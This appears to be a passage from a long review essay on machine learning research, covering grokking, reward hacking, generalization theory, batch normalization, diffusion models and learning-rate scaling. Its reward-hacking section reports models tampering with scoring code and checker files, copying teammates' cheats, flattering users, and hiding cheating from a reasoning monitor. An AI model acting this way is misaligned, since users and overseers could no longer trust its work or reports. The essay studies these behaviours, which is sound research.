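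The length of the delay also depends on chance. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained the same small network five times on addition modulo 97, changing only the random seed. Four networks had delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth hadn't generalized after 400,000. They found that grokking occurs only within a narrow range of weight decay, and they still describe grokking as "poorly understood".

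Gning and Dohmatob (2026) help explain the disagreement in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, posted in October. They analysed a model simple enough to solve exactly, with one weak but reliable clue to the right answer and hundreds of irrelevant inputs. The model quickly fits its examples using the irrelevant inputs and learns the real clue slowly. If the clue is ten times weaker, learning it takes about ten times as long. Weight decay isn't necessary here, and too much of it stops the model from ever reaching the target accuracy. A second kind of delay appears when there are nearly as many irrelevant inputs as examples, because the model is slow to unlearn what it learned from the irrelevant inputs. The two delays can produce similar curves.

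That suggests grokking may have no single cause. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) criticizes existing studies for describing grokking more than they predict it. This is a little unfair to Varma and colleagues, but it is right about the delay. Researchers know several things that can cause a delay, but they can't yet tell which of them is causing it in a new network.

### Whether deployed models grok

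There are good reasons to doubt that language models grok in ordinary training. They usually see each piece of text about once, so they have little chance to memorise everything and then keep training for a thousand times as long. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) call grokking an edge case that developers of frontier models needn't worry about. They point out that attempts to find its standard form in realistic settings have failed. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weak and the setup non-standard. According to Jeffares and van der Schaar, such results depend on starting weights much larger than usual.

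Grokking isn't guaranteed even in arithmetic. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports a single run in which a model with 10.6 million weights trained for 1.5 million steps and still got none of 40 unseen problems right. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tested this more systematically and found that fewer model sizes grok consistently as the modulus grows. At moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no size tested showed delayed generalization in all ten runs.

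The main evidence on the other side comes from *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten saved copies of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights that counts as deployed because outsiders can download it. They treated a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it had become low and stayed low. They then matched groups of memorised texts to similar benchmark questions on maths, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge. Accuracy on the questions typically rose well after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts memorised later. They call this "local" grokking because the whole model did not generalize at a single moment.

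Li and colleagues also examined how OLMoE routes text internally. Each layer has many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. After memorization, the routes for different texts became more alike, which suggests that the model was reusing the same computations. This evidence is correlational, because Li and colleagues didn't change the routes to see whether generalization changed too.

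The bigger problem is the comparison between training and test data. Power and colleagues tested their networks on unseen equations from the same table. A maths benchmark differs in many ways from a web page about maths, and a model may do better on it later simply because it has read other useful text. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) also object that Li and colleagues had no held-out set like the original one, and that they gave each saved copy of the model some extra training before testing it, which may have affected the results.

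In June 2026, Muckatira and colleagues published an experiment designed to be a closer match. They trained language models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on ordinary web text and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A pair counted as seen if the key phrase ("this sketch" or "this sketches") had appeared word for word in the training text, and as unseen otherwise. On five kinds of grammar, the main model, with 60 million weights, reached 80% accuracy on seen pairs 100 to 900 training steps before it did on unseen pairs. Splitting the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes seldom produced lags as long.

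The five kinds remained from an initial 67 after several rounds of selection. Most of the selection was reasonable, since a lag is impossible to measure if the model learns a rule at once or never learns it. But the last step dropped a sixth kind because it showed no lag, so the fair count is five out of six. Phrases that occur word for word in the training text probably also contain words that are more common, which might make them easier, and the random splits don't control for that. The lag on unseen pairs was also short, at most 900 steps, compared with about a million for the division network. Both studies support the modest claim that language models learn some things for familiar cases first and extend them to unfamiliar cases later. Neither found a language model that stayed near chance on unseen cases for most of its training and then suddenly got them right.

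### Early understanding, or a laboratory case

Grokking could still become important. *Agentic Large Language Models* argues that developers are running out of high-quality text, and that training much longer on the same data might improve generalization. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) suggests that training until a model groks may be necessary when examples are scarce, though it found no benefit when they were plentiful. If developers start training this way, they will already have a detailed analysis of a circuit, a theory that has made successful predictions, and ways to shorten the delay before generalization. They had nothing comparable for in-context learning when OpenAI began selling GPT-3.

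However, grokking was unusually easy to explain. Researchers knew the correct rule in advance, and they could repeat the experiment as often as they liked. One of Manir and Rupa's runs, with 400,000 steps, took about ten minutes on a laptop. Nobody can write down the correct rule for most of what a chatbot does, or retrain a large one hundreds of times. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. We therefore can't infer much from the speed of this work about how quickly researchers could explain a behaviour found in a product.

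Jeffares and van der Schaar take the sensible middle position that such puzzles are mainly useful for testing broader theories. For example, while studying grokking, Prieto and colleagues found a numerical fault in the softmax function and a more stable replacement. That could help developers whether or not their models grok.

On the present evidence, grokking is a laboratory case, because the one study of a released model doesn't establish that the model groks.

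### The dates

Grokking has no agreed deployment date, so the figures in the last column start from the first report. Varma and colleagues date the discovery to 2021, which would make each figure up to a year larger. Nobody seems to have predicted such a long delay.

| Event | Date | Years after first report |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and description (Power and colleagues) | January 2022 | 0 |
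| Fix by adding data (Power and colleagues) | January 2022 | 0 |
| Small-model mechanism, for addition (Nanda and colleagues) | January 2023 | 1.0 |
| Forecast of new effects in small models (Varma and colleagues) | September 2023 | 1.7 |
| Fix with the same data (Kumar and colleagues) | October 2023 | 1.8 |
| Possible case in a released model, disputed (Li and colleagues) | June 2025 | 3.4 |
| Forecast of the delay, partial (Truong and colleagues) | March 2026 | 4.2 |
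| Deployment of a model that clearly groks | None established by December 2026 | – |
| Tested mechanism in a model of the deployed kind | None by December 2026 | at least 4.9 |

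## Reward hacking was predicted early. Did that prevent it?

Reward hacking is scoring well on the measured reward while failing at what the designer wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever it sees no mess could switch off its camera. Researchers had named this problem, explained why to expect it and published an example years before chatbots went on sale, but it still appeared in products.

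### Early warnings and a boat race

The worry about reward hacking is older than deep learning. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) traces it to a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The general problem is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Economists call this Goodhart's law, usually credited to a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective. It also mentions an experiment that Bird and Layzell reported in 2002, in which a program evolved electronic circuits by trial and error. The circuit was supposed to generate its own steady signal, but it became a radio and picked up the signal from nearby computers.

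*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) listed reward hacking as one of five research problems for modern machine learning. It argued that reward hacking has general causes beyond careless design. Designers can seldom measure the true goal, so they train on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for it. In one example, a cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, but if the designer rewards bleach use, the robot may pour bleach down the drain.

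Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, much as longer programs have more bugs. Some trained agents were already winning video games by exploiting glitches, so the paper was early only in predicting that reward hacking would spread. They listed ten possible remedies, such as capping the reward or planting fake loopholes to catch a cheating agent, and thought a full solution would be very difficult.

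The best-known example came six months later, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished, but it scored 20% more than human players on average. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, a small reward along the way that makes a long task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which strategy is best. Here circling scored more points than racing, so the cause of this hack was clear to anyone who watched the boat.

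OpenAI suggested that a little human feedback might have prevented it, but also warned that a reward learned by a neural network could have its own faults, because adversarial examples might earn high reward for bad results. Developers later made human feedback a standard part of chatbot training, and the learned reward became another proxy that models could exploit.

### When is a proxy safe?

Skalse and colleagues asked when improving a proxy reward could make the true result worse. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

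proxy(A) > proxy(B), but true(A) < true(B)

where each term is the total reward that the policy can expect.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (1) above cleaning the other two rooms (0), while the true rewards are 1 and 2. If the robot earns 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is safe, because leaving out only the kitchen can't reverse the true ranking of any two options.

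The second proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic one day in ten, and does nothing else, earns an average of 0.1 on both rewards. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the first robot higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

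This is a strong reason to expect trouble, but it is weak evidence about any particular product, because one bad pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training never comes near either of them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict one, under which reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it would be under a base policy, such as typical human driving.

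### How much optimisation is too much?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much a developer can optimise against a proxy before further optimisation stops helping. The proxies were reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Since human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the large one, optimised a language model against a small one, and checked the results with the large one.

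In the simplest method, called best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The true score, as the large model measured it, followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model (it is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the KL divergence). The constant α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1:

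| d | Calculation | True score R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 × 1 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 × 0.75 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 5 × 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 × 0.25 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 × 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 × (−0.2) | −2.4 |

The true score peaks at d = α/2β = 5. At d = 10 the model is no better than the original, although its proxy score is higher than ever. Over-optimisation starts at 5, but under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, reward hacking starts only beyond 10, where the model is worse than the original.

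Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had tried at most 1,000 answers per question (d ≈ 2.4), and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers (d ≈ 3.2). Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, followed a related curve, R = d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second curve also fits training methods that use no separate reward model.

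Random error in the proxy can't explain why the true score falls. Suppose the proxy is the true score plus noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. Answers that score 2 points above the mean on the proxy then have true scores that average 1 point above the mean. Half of the apparent gain is false, but the true score still rises with the proxy. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed must have a further cause, such as a reward model that badly overrates certain unusual answers.

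Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. A common safeguard, a penalty for moving far from the original model, did no more than stopping early, though that result may depend on the training settings. Gao and colleagues did not find an equally neat rule for the amount of data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* was still working towards accurate laws in September 2026. Finding the peak is also hard in practice, because a developer has to measure the true score and only an artificial experiment has a perfect judge available at any time.

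### The flattering chatbot

Sycophancy is a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues documented it in language models in October 2023, and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI nevertheless released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

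OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what probably went wrong. The training reward combined several signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

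The checks before release also relied on proxies. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the new version, but the trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to win approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway because the trial users liked it. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

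### Cheating on coding tests

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats a chatbot that flatters its users and a program that fakes its test results as examples of the same problem. Any practical reward reduces a complicated goal to a simple score, so some bad behaviour scores well, and training leads the model to whichever bad behaviour is easiest to produce. When a program checks the answers, the easiest behaviour may be to tamper with the check.

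METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found many such cases in OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write fast code. The scoring program had already computed the correct answer, and o3 wrote code that searched the computer's memory for that answer and returned it. The code also switched off a step needed for accurate timing, so it appeared to run almost instantly.

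How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in every run on one task from another set, RE-Bench. Across RE-Bench as a whole, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common as on HCAST, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring program there, or because the tasks were harder. METR thinks it may have missed many cases.

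Ignorance could explain the boat-race agent's behaviour, since it had no information about what a race is for, but it doesn't explain o3's. After o3 produced the plan to steal the answer, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. Even when the prompt presented the task as part of scientific research with real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs, though METR concedes that the scenario still looked somewhat artificial. A smaller check by other researchers, *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, also found that o3 cheated more than four other models did, often when told not to.

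### Where models pick up the habit

A model earns no reward during METR's tests. METR suspects that models learn to cheat in training, where cheating does earn reward, and then keep cheating in the tests. Two studies from 2026 support this.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight situations in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, the model keeps sales records and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. They compared four pairs of publicly available models, each pair being a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The model cheated more after this training in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on the coding tasks, which resemble the training most closely, and 43% on the others.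 Some of the increase may reflect skill, because a few of the models weren't capable enough to cheat before this training.

Telling a model not to use a specific trick reduced cheating in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already cheated rarely. The rate fell almost to zero on the sales task and fell less on the coding tasks. Ordinary users would benefit less from such instructions because they don't know in advance which trick to forbid.

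*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) looked at an earlier stage of training. Its models had to combine given numbers to reach a target number, but could also edit the file that checked the answer. Developers often prepare a model for such tasks by training it on a stronger model's solutions, keeping only those that pass the check. Khalifa and colleagues did the same with 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating.

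When the group applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to cheat. After training on the examples first, several of the others learned it too, and one with 7 billion weights ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, still didn't cheat. In another experiment, with three smaller models, the group kept the number of examples at 2,000 and changed the share that were cheats. The models began to cheat sooner when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. Because nothing else changed, this is good evidence that the cheats in the examples caused the difference. It also shows how an ordinary filtering step can pass cheating from one model to another.

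In June 2026, Çağatan and Zhao published *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, in which they gave language models a text version of the boat race. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping back and forth between two squares, while a Qwen3 reasoning model completed laps. Confusion explains the loop at least as well as reward hacking does, even though the loop resembles the 2016 result. GPT-5-mini collected less of the measured reward than the Qwen3 model (9 against 24), and nobody had told either model what the goal was. The second half of the study is more relevant. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the measured reward in similar environments, the gap between measured and true reward grew.

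How far reward hacking generalises is less clear. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned reward hacking in coding environments from the company's own production training. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the training also included synthetic documents, and the models became strongly and consistently misaligned in other ways. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite the study, along with a related one, as evidence that rewarding hacks can lead to sabotage and deception. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* reports an experiment using reinforcement learning alone, in which the model sometimes found new hacks in new environments and otherwise changed very little. The synthetic documents may account for the difference.

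One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour. This can make the model less likely to show that behaviour later, when nobody asks for it. Tan and colleagues reported this effect in October 2025. Khalifa and colleagues tested inoculation prompting against cheating, along with penalties and other prompts, and found that these remedies involve trade-offs.

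### Cheating that spreads between agents

The warnings of 2016 mostly concerned a single agent and its reward. By 2026 companies were running AI agents in teams whose members read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on whether cheating spreads in such teams. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

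Working alone, 7% of agents cheated in the first experiment. In a later one, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' work:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. A warning from an honest agent helped a great deal when the file hadn't marked the cheat as accepted, and 20% of agents cheated. When the file had marked it as accepted, 82% cheated despite the warning.

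Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may simply provide a method that works. The experiments support both. When lone agents read a single sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, cheating rose from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68, although they had seen no cheat to copy. Many agents also copied cheats marked as rejected, which gave them a method but no permission.

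The effect carried over to a second problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty file. It nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, rising from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

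Models differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so it is still unknown how often such outbreaks start on their own in commercial use.

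### Missing knowledge or commercial incentives?

By the end of 2022 a developer could know that almost any proxy reward is hackable and that optimising it too hard eventually does harm. That was enough to justify looking for reward hacking in every new model. But the developer could not have predicted from this that reasoning models would start tampering with tests around 2024 and 2025, or how often they would do it. Nor could the developer have predicted that a couple of hundred bad examples could be enough to start the behaviour, or that one agent's accepted cheat could lead to others. Even the expectation that better models will hack more is only partly right. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, and some very capable models now have among the lowest cheating rates.

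The theory also provided no reliable remedy. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried penalising cheating during training, using a monitor that read the model's written reasoning to detect it. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. METR recommends fixing the loophole in the scoring program instead of punishing the model. This is safer, but it requires finding every loophole.

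METR also points out that reward hacking annoys customers, so companies have a commercial reason to get rid of it. Models from several companies still did it in 2025, which suggests that the developers didn't know how to stop it.

But a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why the companies released these models. METR found o3's cheating in tests before its release. According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Anthropic attributed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to write code for specific test cases partly to rewards in training, in a report from the month the model launched. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, and the company could have avoided the problem by keeping the old version. Neither METR nor OpenAI names revenue or competition as a reason for these releases, so the evidence for commercial pressure is indirect. Still, the companies could have waited, and apparently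 judged the models useful enough to release with a known or suspected fault.

The two explanations therefore apply to different products. Developers had no way to remove the behaviour from the coding models and chose to release them anyway. The sycophantic update was easier to avoid, because sycophancy had been a documented problem for a year and a half and a test for it would probably have caught the update.

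### The dates

The first product with reward hacking is hard to date. The lags below are measured from October 2023, when Sharma and colleagues documented sycophancy. Chatbots already on sale very probably had it by then. But OpenAI had released models trained on human feedback in 2022. If those models already had the problem, the two theoretical papers from late 2022 came slightly after deployment instead of a year before it, and the later lags are longer.

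The boat race counts here as a small-model mechanism because the layout of the targets explains the behaviour, though not what happened inside the network. Restoring the old GPT-4o fixed one product but didn't solve the general problem.

| Event | Date | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| General warning (Wiener) | 1960 | about −63 |
| Prediction that reward hacking would become more common (Amodei and colleagues) | June 2016 | −7.3 |
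| Documentation and small-model mechanism, for one hack (OpenAI's boat race) | December 2016 | −6.8 |
| Theory of when a proxy is unhackable (Skalse and colleagues) | September 2022 | −1.1 |
| Description, and forecast in an artificial test (Gao and colleagues) | October 2022 | −1.0 |
| Deployment | by October 2023 | – |
| Fix for one product (return to the old GPT-4o) | April 2025 | – |
| Tested mechanism, for part of the cause (Khalifa and colleagues) | 2026 | +2 to +3 |
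| Reliable forecast of how often a new model will cheat | None by December 2026 | at least +3.2 |
| General fix | None by December 2026 | – |

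## Which training methods came from theory, and which worked before anyone knew why?

Developers did not intend grokking, reward hacking or the other behaviours covered so far, but they do choose their training methods, so theory has a better chance of coming first. It did for diffusion models, which most image generators use, and for a rule for setting learning rates. But one very popular method spread with an explanation that is probably wrong, and researchers still disagree about why large networks work on new data.

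### Why large networks generalize

A model generalizes if it does well on examples outside its training data. Classical learning theory can guarantee this for simple kinds of model. In the simplest case, a learner picks one model from a fixed list. With high probability, every model on the list then satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(number of models) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n]

where n is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 models, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.01, so the test error is at most one percentage point above the training error. A network with 1.6 million weights of 32 bits each amounts to a list of about 2^53,000,000 models. The formula then allows a gap of about 1,900 percentage points, which is no guarantee at all.

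Theorists hoped that training reaches only a small, simple part of this enormous list. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that hope by giving every training image in CIFAR-10 a random label, so that there was nothing to learn. They got these results with a network of about that size:

| Labels in training | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
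|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 89% |
| Correct, without the usual guards against overfitting | 100% | 86% |
| Random, also without those guards | 100% | 10% (chance) |

On ImageNet, a network memorised 95% of about a million random labels, though nobody had adjusted its settings for the task. Memorising random labels took only modestly longer than learning real ones.

The last two experiments in the table used the same network and training procedure. A guarantee that depends only on those two must therefore allow for the 90-point gap with random labels, so it can't explain why the gap was only 14 points with correct ones. The middle row shows that the usual regularization methods, weight decay and random cropping of the images, account for only about 3 points.

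After 2016, theorists tried to guarantee upper limits on a network's error using calculations that also depended on its trained weights, which differ between real and random labels. The April 2026 forum post *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* describes how Nagarajan and Kolter tested several of these guarantees in 2019. As they added training examples, the networks' real error fell but the guaranteed upper limit rose.

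A network trained to tell apart points on two spheres, one slightly larger than the other, did well on new points. But when each training point was moved onto the other sphere, the network got every one wrong, because its boundary bulged around the points it had trained on. The usual kind of guarantee of accuracy on new points has to cover datasets like the moved points too, which makes it useless for ordinary ones.

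Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that this leaves no mystery, because researchers have had suitable guarantees for decades. These guarantees replace ln(number of models) in the formula with ln(1/P), where P is the weight given to a model before anyone sees the data. Models with shorter descriptions get more weight. If a trained network compresses to 10,000 bits, the gap is at most about 26 points with the same n and δ, however many parameters the network has. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels won't compress that far. These guarantees give meaningful numbers even for some models with billions of parameters.

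Wilson also reproduces other supposed oddities of deep learning in simple models. One is double descent, which Belkin and colleagues made famous in 2019. As a model grows, its test error falls, rises until the model is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly, and then falls again.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, doubt explanations of generalization based on simplicity. The length of a description depends on the language used, so no model is simple in itself. They argue that classical theorems linked generalization to the simplicity of a whole class of models, and that no theorem links it to the simplicity of an individual model.

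This seems too harsh on Wilson, whose formula is a theorem. But the theorem holds for any weights fixed in advance, so simplicity has no special role in it. It can certify a finished network without explaining why training found a compressible one, or why compressible networks suit photographs.

Part of the answer is known for linear models. Suppose the data require only that w₁ + w₂ = 2. The pairs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (100, −98) all fit perfectly, but gradient descent starting from zero reaches (1, 1), which has the smallest sum of squares. Zhang and colleagues pointed out this tendency in 2016 and warned that small weights don't always mean better generalization. Simon and colleagues still list it as an open problem whether deep networks minimise some kind of complexity.

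### Batch normalization

While a network trains, the numbers that each layer gets from the layer before keep changing. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, called this "internal covariate shift" and argued that it slows training. Researchers had known since the 1990s that rescaling a network's inputs speeds up training. Ioffe and Szegedy extended the idea to the inner layers, rescaling each neuron's values over the small batch of examples in a training step:

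new value = (value − batch mean) ÷ √(batch variance)

If a neuron's values for four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean and the variance are both 5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the square root of the variance gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network can then scale and shift these values by amounts it learns.

With batch normalization, one image classifier reached the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. By 2018, most deep learning models used the method by default, in research and in practice, according to *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018).

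Santurkar and colleagues doubted that normalization helps by keeping a network's values stable, so they added random noise after each normalization and changed the noise's average and spread at every step. This made the values less stable than in a network with no normalization, yet the noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary normalized one and much better than the unnormalized one. When they added the same noise to the unnormalized network, it didn't train at all.

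Internal covariate shift could mean something broader than changes in averages and spreads, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much each layer's gradient changed when the earlier layers updated. Normalization often made this change larger.

Their own explanation is that normalization makes the loss smoother, which allows larger steps. For example, if a single weight w has loss ½cw², where c is the curvature, one step of gradient descent multiplies w by (1 − ηc), where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.3 and the curvature is 10, the factor is −2, so w doubles in size at every step and training diverges. If the curvature is 2, the factor is 0.4 and w shrinks towards its best value, 0. In their image network, normalization reduced how much gradients changed along each step by a factor of nearly 100.

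Other ways of rescaling the values gave similar speed-ups and smoothing, even though they made the values less stable. This fits the new explanation but doesn't show that smoothness was the cause, because each method changed other things too. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) accepts the evidence against the original explanation, but adds that a firm conclusion about the loss would require knowing its curvature in every direction. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) also explains the benefit without internal covariate shift, and argues that nobody had defined the term precisely enough to test the idea properly.

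Batch normalization came from a theory of sorts, which was useful because it led Ioffe and Szegedy to try something that worked. The theory was probably wrong, but nobody learned this from the method's three years of success.

### From thermodynamics to image generators

Diffusion models have a sounder theoretical origin. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015) took its central idea from the physics of systems that are still changing, such as a drop of ink spreading through water. A diffusion model learns to run a similar process backwards. In a common version:

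1. The training program mixes random noise into an image: noisy pixel = √a × pixel + √(1 − a) × noise. The number a runs from 1 (no noise) down to nearly 0 (almost all noise).
2. The network sees the noisy image and estimates the noise. The loss is the squared error of the estimate.
3. To make a new image, a program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, over many steps.

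Suppose a is 0.64, a pixel is 0.5 and the noise is −1. The noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. A network that correctly estimates the noise can recover the original as (−0.2 + 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. No network could do this in one step from pure noise, which contains no information about the original image. But when each step adds only a little noise, the reverse of that step has a simple mathematical form that a network can learn. Both the training task and the method for generating images came from the theory.

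Diffusion models took another five years to produce good pictures. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) found a new connection between diffusion and an existing method for removing noise, and used it to choose a better-weighted loss. Their model set a record on CIFAR-10 for a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. On larger pictures, it roughly matched a leading model of another type.

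In August 2022, Stability AI offered researchers Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that turns a written description into a picture (*Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*). It released the model to the public on 22 August, as Willison (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*. Anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run the model at home, and the licence allowed commercial use.

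However, the theory did not explain how diffusion models create new images. A network that did step 2 perfectly for its training images could only regenerate those images. Diffusion models are useful because they do this step imperfectly, in a way that produces new images, which makes them another case of the generalization puzzle. According to Simon and colleagues, work from 2024 and 2025 accurately predicts some of what diffusion models generate by assuming that the networks favour local detail and adapt to the geometry of the image. By then, image generators trained with the theory-based method had been on sale for two years or more.

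### Settings that carry over to larger models

Developers would rather find the best learning rate on a small model and copy it to a very large one than train the large model twenty times. But under the standard set-up, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider (has more neurons per layer).

With random starting weights, a neuron's sum over n inputs grows only as √n because the terms mostly cancel, but a training step shifts the sum in proportion to n because its changes are coordinated and add up. In a network 32 times as wide, the same learning rate can therefore move a neuron's output about 32 times as far. Goodfellow's account of adversarial examples uses the same arithmetic.

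The maximal update parametrization, or μP, corrects for this with a separate rule for each type of layer:

learning rate = base rate × width^c

Greg Yang and colleagues derived the exponents by analyzing how a network behaves as its width goes to infinity. In that limit, if training neither diverges nor stalls, the network's internal features either stay frozen, as in the "lazy" networks from the work on grokking, or change during training. Since most tasks require features to change, μP uses the exponents that let them change as much as possible without making training diverge.

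For inner layers under Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, c is −1. If the best learning rate at a width of 256 is 0.01, the best rate at a width of 8,192, which is 32 times as large, should be 0.01 ÷ 32, or about 0.0003. μP also scales the starting weights and the final output.

In 2022 Yang and colleagues tested this on transformers of different widths, trained on text from Wikipedia. With the standard set-up, the best learning rate fell as width increased. With μP, the best base rate stayed almost the same, so they could predict a good rate for a wide model from experiments on narrow ones, which take less compute to train.

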